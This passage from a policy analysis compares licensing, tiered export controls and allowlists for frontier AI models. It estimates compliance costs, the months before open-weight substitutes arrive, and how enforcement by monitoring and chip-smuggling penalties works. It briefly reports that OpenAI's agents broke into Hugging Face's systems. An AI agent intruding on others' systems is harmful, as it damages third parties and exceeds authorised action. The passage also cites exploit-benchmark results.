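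The monthly benefit of a model should be the gain over the best model that users can still get. If a consultancy earns $10,000 a month more with the new model than with no model, and $8,000 more with an older one, losing the new model costs it $2,000 a month. What customers pay for a model is a rough minimum for its value to them, but not for its advantage over the next best model.

The share should also reflect benefit, not the number of users. An allowlist might admit 1% of applicants, but if they maintain widely used software, they could account for 40% of the total benefit. Refusing the other 99% would then lose only 60% of that benefit. Limited computing capacity can reduce the loss further. Leicht argues that serving an additional customer is expensive for frontier providers, and a provider at capacity can serve one customer only by giving another less. Refusing one user then frees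 capacity for others, which offsets some of the loss.

For the June suspension, the share was 100% and the wait about 0.6 months. Users therefore lost about 60% of a month's extra benefit from the two models, and an analyst would need usage figures from Anthropic to put a value on that loss. As RUSI notes, the government's order came three days after Fable 5 launched, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. The same suspension a year later would have caused a far larger loss. This calculation may also miss some of the harm. According to an article in Lawfare, other governments learn not to depend on access that can disappear overnight.

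The three-number estimate works best when a regime delays one model and leaves later ones on schedule. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a model in which an AI company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. If extra safety work takes computing power from customers, they lose service now but future capabilities arrive on time. If it takes computing power from capability research, those capabilities arrive later and customers wait for each of them. A review after training resembles the first case if the developer can keep working on the next model. A development licence that holds up training is closer to the second, so the analyst should count the delay to later models too.

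Gan also avoids assigning a cost to catastrophe. The regulator in the model minimizes risk while keeping the loss to customers under a cap and meeting a deadline for each new capability. Analysts who disagree about the cost of a disaster could compare access regimes the same way, by fixing the loss to users and seeing which prevents more harm.

Delay can also have benefits. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for flaws. Early access to an AI model lets the bank make repairs before the attacker can start. The best policy may be to withhold the AI model, stage access to it or release it at once, depending partly on how much everyone else loses by waiting. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case for a short head start. Legal liability affects how hard the bank works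 during that time. But the attacker will hurry if it expects the bank to repair its software quickly, and some of the bank's extra spending will be wasted.

### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

Fixed compliance costs are harder on small companies. If an application costs $2 million to prepare, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 million and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. A large company can also spread the cost of its legal department over many models.

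This is a strong objection to a regime that covers every model, but a much weaker one if the regime covers only frontier models, whose developers need a lot of money anyway. For a company that has spent $500 million on training, the same application adds 0.4% to that cost.

A government can scale duties to size or capability. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system modelled on bank regulation, where institutions whose failure would do more damage face stricter requirements. One of its measures multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. If two models have the same training compute and autonomy, but one has a reach of 0.8 and the other 0.02, the first scores 40 times higher and its developer has to do more testing. Mehta would spare small and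 open-source projects heavy compliance, but would give very capable models a minimum reach score so that developers could not avoid all duties by keeping them isolated.

Mehta designed the system for models that developers use internally and treats release as a later phase. The system is harder to apply to access for open-weight models, because their reach can grow from tiny to enormous within a month of release. If an exemption meant to protect competition lets a small developer publish a dangerous model, people can use that model as a substitute for the ones the government restricts.

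Scaling the paperwork also doesn't shorten the wait for approval. A start-up with one product and monthly expenses of $10 million spends $30 million during a three-month review, far more than the application itself costs. A large company can sell its existing models in the meantime. A short legal deadline for the review may therefore help a small developer more than simpler paperwork would.

The Stimson Center warns that export controls and gated releases could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. That would be a harm even if the companies kept their prices low. But less competition may also improve safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, as more companies join the race,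 each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, and the risk of a harmful outcome rises.

The result depends on the model's assumption that being first is enormously valuable, and it concerns the number of developers in the race. It gives no reason to limit how many hospitals or security companies can use a finished AI model, and it does not show that a monopoly is safe. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a government may lose power over an AI provider that becomes too big to fail, although it accepts that access is harder to control in a decentralised market. An analyst should record the effects on prices, safety and political power separately, because a regime that reduces the number of developers could improve one and worsen the others.

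### The cost assumptions behind each regime

The table lists starting assumptions for a hosted model, with a licence that covers release but not training. Each assumption depends on how the regime is designed.

| Cost | Licensing | Tiered export control | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the regime | The authority tests each covered model; the cost grows with the number of models and developers | The government checks recipients and investigates diversion; the cost grows with the number of recipients | The developer or government vets applicants and monitors users; the cost grows with both |
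| Complying | A few developers prepare long applications | Providers identify recipients, cheaply by company and expensively by nationality | Many applicants each prove their identity and the purpose of their work |
| Lost benefits | Nearly all users wait until the review ends | Users in refused groups lose access while the control lasts; everyone does if the provider cannot tell them apart | Everyone outside the list waits for a place or for general release |
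| Reduced competition | Small developers suffer most from fixed costs and waiting | Domestic suppliers lose foreign sales, and foreign rivals may gain them | Companies admitted early gain an advantage over those still waiting |

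## Estimating who takes part

Spending on a regime achieves little if misusers can get the same capability from someone who ignores its rules, so an estimate of participation has to cover three groups. The first is domestic developers, which the government can reach through its own courts. The second is allied states, whose people want the model and whose governments can support or undermine the restriction. The third is suppliers outside the regime, which can offer a similar model without following the rules. In late 2026, the most important of these are Chinese developers of open-weight models.

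Licensing depends most on domestic developers. A compulsory licence binds every company that stays in the country, but a voluntary review can fail if one leading developer declines to take part. Allied states matter less because few of them host a developer that could release an equivalent model. The National Law Review names France's Mistral as the only company outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as near the frontier.

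A tiered export control requires more of allies. The Diffusion Framework's favoured tier made sense only if companies in that tier did not pass chips or weights on to buyers who had been denied them.

An allowlist works only if every developer with a comparable model uses one. If Anthropic limits a model to 200 organisations and a rival sells an equally capable one to any paying customer, Anthropic's list doesn't keep the capability from anyone. Allied governments don't need to act for the list to work, but those left off it may support a rival supplier.

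No American regime can compel a developer in Beijing to withhold its weights, so the useful estimate for outside suppliers is how long they will take to catch up.

### From a lag to a denial window

Nobody knows in advance when a substitute will arrive and end the denial window. Analysts estimate the date from the lag, which is the time that open-weight models have recently taken to match closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as *D* − *T*, where *D* is the open-weight model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. By this method, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, having matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a general index.

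To forecast a denial window, an analyst can add the lag to the date when a closed model first had the capability, then subtract the date when the restriction began:

denial window = (*T* + lag) − start of restriction

The choice of *T* can matter as much as the lag. The June export controls began three days after Fable 5 launched. If Fable 5 was the first model with the dangerous capability, a substitute would arrive four to seven months later, between October 2026 and January 2027, and the window would be about as long as the lag. However, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which had similar skills, on 7 April. If the lag is counted from that date, the substitute would arrive between August and November, and the window would be two to five months. A closed model that anyone can use also counts as a substitute, so GPT-5.5 would count if Anthropic's claim about it was right.

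The forecast assumes that future open-weight models will catch up as fast as past ones did. It also uses only capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. The lag for the remaining capabilities can't be measured yet, and leaving them out makes the average lag too short.

### Current measurements

Three organisations publish most of the evidence. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 analysis reported an average lag of three months, and its May 2026 analysis reported four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later measurement for cyber tasks alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* that July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills, and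 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was its first public analysis of the lag.

| Measured by | Published | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Leading models, averaged | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Leading models since January, averaged | General index | 4 months |
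| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from educational testing. Each model *i* has a capability *θ*ᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the model's chance of success is *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ). The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability, so a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. For the May evaluation, CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave each of the five domains equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated capability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight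 months older.

AISI compares models more directly. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

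### Why the figures differ

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, not eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which developers could not have tuned their models to. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That could explain why yaroslavvb's figure for GLM-5.2 is little more than half of CAISI's.

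Changing the subjects tested can also change the measured lag. Abstract reasoning was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas in May, and CAISI's July evaluation had no benchmark for it. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may therefore come from leaving out abstract reasoning.

Testing conditions can make the lag look longer or shorter. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. According to the LessWrong analysis, outside companies hosting these models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag. CAISI avoided that problem by running the weights on its own servers. Release dates add another error. If leading closed models come out two months apart, judging that an open-weight model matches one instead of the next changes the lag by two months.

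It is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that it had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. On AISI's cyber tests, it fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch's general figure rose slightly, and Epoch's cyber figure in October was at the top of AISI's range. A starting estimate of four to eight months fits most of these results. An analyst should test both ends, because the upper end is twice the lower.

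### One dangerous capability

An average over many tasks can hide a much longer lag in turning software flaws into working attacks, the capability that led the government to act. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to Mythos Preview's 99.5%. But it scored only 21.4%, against Mythos Preview's 57.2%, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

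Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the same problem. It did well enough on general tests to top a major coding leaderboard, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, running any code it chose on the target, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, so it had some capability.

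The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one explanation for the gap. A model trained on a closed model's answers will learn little about attacks if the closed model refuses to write them. If so, an access regime that keeps a model's outputs from competitors can lengthen its own denial window. Leicht similarly argues that developers 6–9 months behind rely partly on distillation, which needs largely unrestricted API access. The evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills.

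A model can also be dangerous well before it matches the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Restricting access to frontier models could no longer deny others that capability, even though GLM-5.3 was still 6–7 months behind overall on cyber tasks.

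The hardware needed to run a substitute model gives only a little protection against misuse. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model's weights take up 1.51 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop. But someone who wants to misuse the model can rent a server. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's posted prices, and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

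### How excluded states can respond

Not all allied governments opposed restriction. ORF Middle East reported in May that the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had called uncontrolled availability of models like Mythos a "systemic risk". Around the same time, India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and payment authorities, and the European Central Bank gathered risk officers from eurozone lenders. These officials feared what others might do with the model, which suggests that some allies might support a regime that included their own defenders.

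The June suspension made such support harder to get. At the G7 summit, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* draws on a workshop held five days after the Commerce Department's letter. It says the main international reaction concerned American control over access rather than the dangerous capabilities that prompted the letter.

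A state that fears being cut off can seek better guarantees from its supplier. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends agreements between governments and developers that protect against rising prices, reduced supply when computing power is short, and a complete cutoff. He has also suggested offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If Washington then ordered a cutoff, those companies would have a reason to lobby against it, because their expensive data centres would sit idle. But a developer's promise alone would not have helped in June, since Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign users. Stanford FSI adds that many countries do not trust American assurances, that some have nothing to offer in return, and that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before companies find other partners.

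Middle powers could instead pool their purchasing power to support a "third stack" of open-weight models and varied hardware. Each member would be tempted to leave for a private deal with Washington, which would have a motive to offer one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, as evidence that allies will pay to duplicate a service the United States controls. Galileo is better evidence that middle powers would want a third stack than that pooling their purchasing power would work, because a navigation satellite stays useful for years and a frontier model is out of date within months.

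Almost no country can build a frontier model alone. The United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country took two years to match today's spending, the frontier would by then cost between 4 and 12 times as much. Leicht thinks a weaker model shared among allies is still worth having as a fallback, provided governments do not force their own companies to use it.

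Adopting open-weight models is the fastest response and the one most likely to weaken a regime. Singapore's national model, SEA-LION, moved to a base from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen too. These countries depend on Beijing to allow future releases, though they can keep the weights they have already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China might restrict its developers if, for example, attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Such restrictions would lengthen the denial window for later models without any American action.

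Most governments will combine these options. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) lists hedging as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower and sharing sovereignty. The speed of each response matters most for comparing regimes. A company can start using an open-weight model within days, while a pooled or national project is unlikely to matter within a window of four to eight months.

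### Did buyers switch?

Most of the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, the best-known sign of switching, came before the suspension and so cannot be a response to it. ORF Middle East put their share of usage at over 45% in April, and it later reached about 61%.

The later increase is hard to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights four days after the Commerce Department's letter, so buyers had a better and cheaper product to try just as they gained a reason to distrust American ones. Anthropic had also shut the models off for Americans, which left no unaffected group of its customers to compare with those abroad. A better test would track individual companies and compare how much work Fable 5 users moved to open-weight models with how much similar companies that had relied on OpenAI moved. No one appears to have published such a study. Switching because of the suspension is therefore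 plausible but unmeasured, and an analyst should run the policy comparison with both a low and a high figure for it.

### The Open-Weight Paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access may reduce oversight more than it reduces risk. People who cannot use a monitored service or a model their own regulators supervise turn to informal tools, foreign providers or copies running on private machines. The argument concerns limits on open-weight models, but it applies equally to closed models when rejected customers download a substitute.

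Gomes offers several kinds of evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Free software lets people run smaller models at home, where no provider can see what they do. This evidence doesn't show how many people would otherwise have stayed on a monitored service, and none of it concerns a restriction on a frontier model.

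Even if users can eventually switch to an open-weight model, delaying them by months can be worthwhile. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and until the gap closes, users who leave can only move to something weaker. For example, if 100 people want to misuse a new model and the provider's monitoring would stop 60 of them, the other 40 can misuse it from the first day unless access is restricted. A restriction that nobody evades would block all 100 until an open-weight substitute arrived six months later, when all of them could use the substitute.

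The restriction is no worse after the sixth month, because the 60 people whom the provider stopped could have downloaded the substitute too. It would increase the number of misusers in the long run only if it made the substitute arrive sooner or drove away people who would have stayed with the monitored service and been caught. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that restrictions speed up Chinese developers, while the distillation argument suggests that restrictions slow them down. If the substitute came after three months instead of six, the restriction would still prevent three months of misuse by 40 people, but 100 people would have an unmonitored model three months sooner.

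Honest users also affect the balance, because a company that rebuilds its software around GLM-5.2 may not return to a monitored service when the restriction ends. But using an unmonitored model is not always harmful. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

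Gomes's objection is therefore strongest against a restriction that continues after substitutes exist, or that offers refused users no alternative. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people under oversight. An allowlist that takes applications, or a product that scans customers' code without giving them the model, could keep some of them there too. The June export control offered no such alternative for its first two weeks.

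### Why developers join, and when they would leave

Developers sometimes restrict access for their own benefit. Leicht points out that limits on access protect a new model from distillation, which matters because a developer that loses its lead in six months has only six months to recover its research costs. Developers also lose less revenue by turning customers away when computing power is scarce.

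Government pressure adds to these motives. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The National Law Review recounts that a court blocked parts of the action the next month, but other developers could still see how much a dispute with the administration might harm a company.

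An example with invented figures shows how a developer might weigh a voluntary review. Suppose the review delays a model by one month and costs the developer $200 million in profit. If the developer refuses, it faces a 20% chance of a sudden shutdown that would cost $2 billion. The expected loss from refusing is $400 million, so the developer takes part. It would do better to refuse if the chance of a shutdown fell below 10%, or if the review took more than two months.

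Developers have less reason to comply once a substitute is available. Each month of delay costs them more because waiting customers can go elsewhere, and the government has a weaker case for punishing a release that adds little to what people can already download. One company's departure can have a similar effect, since the remaining companies then lose customers to it. A scheme that begins with every leading developer could therefore collapse quickly, so analysts should not assume that participation declines gradually.

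Developers of open-weight models have less to gain from joining. They cannot charge for a head start on weights that anyone can copy, and the White House framework reportedly does not cover them so far. Some set their own conditions. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a licence that requires certain hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. But the requirement does not apply to internal use, and a criminal running a private copy would have no reason to comply with it.

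### The participation assumptions behind each regime

The table uses an assumed lag of four to eight months for outside suppliers, counted from the first closed model with the dangerous capability. An analyst should replace this range with an estimate specific to that capability if one exists.

| Group | Licensing | Tiered export control | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic developers | All leading developers apply; if review is voluntary, none finds it cheaper to stay out | Developers identify foreign recipients and refuse those without a licence | Every developer with a comparable model restricts it |
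| Allied states | No ally hosts a developer that releases an equivalent without review | Allies stop diversion and do not supply refused buyers themselves | Allies accept a limited number of places and do not back a rival supplier |
| Suppliers outside the regime | No substitute arrives before the review and any repairs are finished | No substitute arrives while the control lasts | No substitute arrives before defenders have fixed the most important flaws |
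| Likeliest cause of failure | A leading developer leaves a voluntary scheme, or an open-weight model overtakes the review | Excluded buyers adopt open-weight models | A rival offers the same capability to everyone |

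## Estimating how well each regime is enforced

Users can evade a regime even when every developer has accepted it, so an analyst has to estimate enforcement separately from participation. The enforcement rate is the share of would-be misusers kept from the model. It depends on three steps: identifying who is asking for access, detecting breaches by those who get it, and imposing a penalty.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a hosted model. An identity check turns away 60 of them. Monitoring catches 20 of the 40 who get in, and the provider closes their accounts, but ten of them return under new names. The regime has then stopped 70 people. In general,

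enforcement rate = *i* + (1 − *i*) × *d* × *s*

where *i* is the share of misusers turned away at the start, *d* is the share of the rest whom the regime detects, and *s* is the share of those detected whom the penalty stops. In the example, that is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. If monitoring caught all 40, the rate would rise only to 80%, because half of them would still come back.

Even 70% may be too high, because the ten who permanently lost their accounts had already used the model, and a few hours may be enough to produce an attack. If early misuse can do serious harm, the analyst should count only the 60 turned away. The same count applies to model weights, because nobody can recall them.

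### When a penalty deters

The formula leaves out people who never try because they fear being punished. A penalty deters someone who weighs gains against risks if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection and punishment, *F* is the penalty (including any confiscated profit) and *G* is the gain from the breach. Suppose a reseller can earn $10 million by diverting controlled chips and risks a penalty of $30 million. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected penalty is $6 million and diversion pays. To deter the reseller, the government has to raise the chance above one third or the penalty above $50 million.

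Penalties for chip smuggling may be close to the point where they start to deter it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that three reported cases likely made about $140 million in profit, an average of $47 million each, and says documented cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. A $200 million penalty would deter smuggling at that average profit only if the chance of punishment exceeded about 23%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that about 25% of diverted computing power is detected, within a range of 10% to 80%. At 25%, the penalty would barely deter smugglers even if every detected case led to punishment. Many detected cases do not, and CNAS notes that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to penalties.

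Deterrence fails when the offender is beyond the state's reach. For a criminal group in a country that will not extradite its members, *F* is close to zero, so even certain detection would not deter it. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so American prosecutors have to pursue sellers and middlemen elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service may value a capability more than any fine a court could impose on its supplier. A shell company worth $1 million cannot pay a $30 million penalty, so its owners have little to fear unless they risk prison. Against such actors, a regime has to rely on refusing or cutting off access, and they may still find a substitute outside the regime.

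### What each regime has to check

A licensing authority has to check the developer's tests, because the developer could leave out bad results or test a different model from the one it releases. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that major cloud platforms produce evaluation reports, but that none signs them cryptographically to prevent tampering. The authority can run the tests itself and compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the weights the developer plans to release. For a hosted model, it would have to repeat the comparison after every change.

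A licensing threshold based on computing power has a similar weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the European, American and British governments have all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

An exporter or provider has to establish the recipient's country or nationality. For chips, location is becoming easier to check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But this method can't locate the person using a model that runs on the chip. A provider can restrict the regions where it offers a model, but it would need identity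 documents to establish nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June.

Under an allowlist, the provider knows who the user is and has to check what they do. Request logs help, but how long they are kept can depend on where the customer bought access. Google's cloud platform stores prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, whatever the developer's own practice. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, and approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. Logs also lack some necessary context. A request to attack a server may look the same whether or not the user owns the server, so the provider needs separate evidence of permission. Monitoring individual requests also raises a legal difficulty, according to Ansari, because it resembles surveillance of communications more than financial reporting.

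### Checking a few parties and checking many

An authority with 20 examiners could assign four to each of five developers. If it had to check an allowlist of 200 organisations, each examiner would be responsible for ten. If it had to check a million individual users, each examiner would have 50,000, and software would have to do most of the checking.

Software that checks many people produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the million users are misusers, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 95 misusers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Investigating every alarm is expensive, and cutting off everyone flagged would harm far more honest users than misusers. The same detector would raise only about two false alarms on a list of 200 organisations.

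A mistake about one developer can matter more than thousands of mistakes about users, because an unsafe model may reach all of that developer's customers. An allowlist of 200 organisations, with up to 25 approved people in each, could cover 5,000 users. It is still easier to enforce than a list of 5,000 unconnected individuals, because a whole organisation can lose access if one person misuses the model.

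### Which tools are ready

Ansari's two taxonomies each rate 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules. The hardware taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers chips and data centres. The September taxonomy covers inference (running a trained model). Both use the same four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative.

The hardware tools usable now are mostly administrative. They include cloud providers' billing records, measurements of a data centre's power use, analysis of trade data, physical inspections, export controls and refusing service to a customer. Software has also recognised AI training from a computer cluster's activity with 95% accuracy in tests across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

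Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into chips all need more research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. That is far too slow for a denial window of four to eight months, unless a government starts work years before the model appears.

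Ansari argues that such mechanisms need not be impossible to defeat. Against companies and criminals, it is enough if evasion costs more than compliance. Against states, tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The first standard is a version of the deterrence condition, since a higher cost of evasion reduces the gain from it. The second helps only if someone can punish the state once inspectors find the evidence.

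Inference tools are more mature. Fifteen of the 20 have commercial versions in production, including account identification, limits on use, output filters and suspension of access. But "deployable" means only that a product exists, and the share of misusers it stops may be unknown. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 as adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against state-level users. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own servers. Retraining defeats the safeguards inside a model, although a provider's external controls may survive. An analyst should use different enforcement rates for amateurs, organised criminals and states, because an average would hide the failures that worry governments most.

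The taxonomies also show that which tools are useful depends on who has authority. Each covers four governance scenarios, three of which roughly overlap. The scenarios are institutional settings rather than combinations of outside conditions.

| Governance scenario | Hardware tools that suit it | Inference tools rated as main levers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation within one country | Cloud records, recognition of AI training, customer identity checks, licensing of large training runs | 7 of 20, including account identity, output filters and suspension |
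| Agreement between two states | Chip location, remote checks of a chip's licence, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | 5 of 20, including secure hardware that proves which model ran, evaluation reports and cross-border monitoring |
| Treaty with a verification body | On-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches, physical inspection | Rated together with agreements between two states |
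| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records, internal licensing, refusal of service | 1 of 20: showing a model's reasoning |
| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | Not rated | 10 of 20, including identity, limits on use and restrictions on AI agents' actions |

A domestic regulator can order a company to filter outputs or suspend a customer, so licensing and allowlists can use many existing tools if the government has power over the provider. States that sign an agreement have less direct control over each provider, but they can create a shared body to verify one another's claims. A tiered export control that depends on foreign companies and governments therefore has a greater need for verification tools, several of which are not ready.

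The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms in the inference taxonomy, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. The hardware taxonomy had no comparable check.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

Export controls on chips have the longest record of enforcement in AI. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure would be about a third of China's total computing power.

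Epoch AI combined two methods to reach this estimate. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists allege were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells, giving about 700,000. The combined median is closer to the higher figure because of how Epoch AI averaged the two skewed distributions.

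Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators confirm 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total is a million at a detection rate of 10%, but only 125,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its central figure of about 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is an informed guess. Its report gives the upper limit for the detection rate as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

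Other estimates are similar. CNAS put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's count of sales in China also draws on CNAS, so these figures are not independent.

Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although customs offices can also classify the same goods differently.

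Calculating an enforcement rate from these figures also requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without the controls. If it would have bought two million H100-equivalents, the controls would have blocked 67% of them at Epoch AI's median, and from 20% to about 86% across its interval. Nobody can observe this baseline directly, so an analyst should vary it as well as the amount of smuggling.

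Evidence from chip controls is also only a rough guide to controls on models. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, considers computing hardware easier to control than algorithms or know-how. Since so many chips still reached China, controls on weights might be even less effective. Controls on hosted access could work better, because the provider can still cut off a user after a breach.

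### Enforcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security

According to CNAS, BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, and about $55 million a year for enforcing all export controls. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though the controls on Russia and on advanced chips had given the agency much more to do. The White House had asked Congress for a total of $313 million for the following year.

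Measures besides more funding could raise the chance of detection. CNAS also recommends requiring companies to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands and rewarding employees who report violations. A similar reward programme under American securities law has helped the government collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Insiders may know about a diversion that an inspector would miss, and the government pays them only if their information leads to a penalty.

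Large prosecutions have begun. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the March 2026 arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to divert servers worth $2.5 billion. The authorities arrested three more people that month in a separate case involving about $170 million of servers. Auditing allegedly failed to prevent diversion in the first case because the defendants deceived the auditors.

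These cases also show how late a penalty can come. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that Super Micro servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but the arrests came about ten months later. For a model, a penalty that slow might deter later offenders but would probably come after the denial window had closed.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, working through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are not licensing, because a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

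A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. If it gained €100 million by hiding a bad test result, the chance of the full fine would have to exceed one in six to deter it. Losing access to the European market could cost the developer much more than the fine.

The powers are too new for anyone to estimate the chance of detection or the usual penalty from completed cases. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules. The law sets the maximum fine, but for now an analyst has to use judgement to estimate how likely regulators are to impose it.

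### Vetting foreign staff

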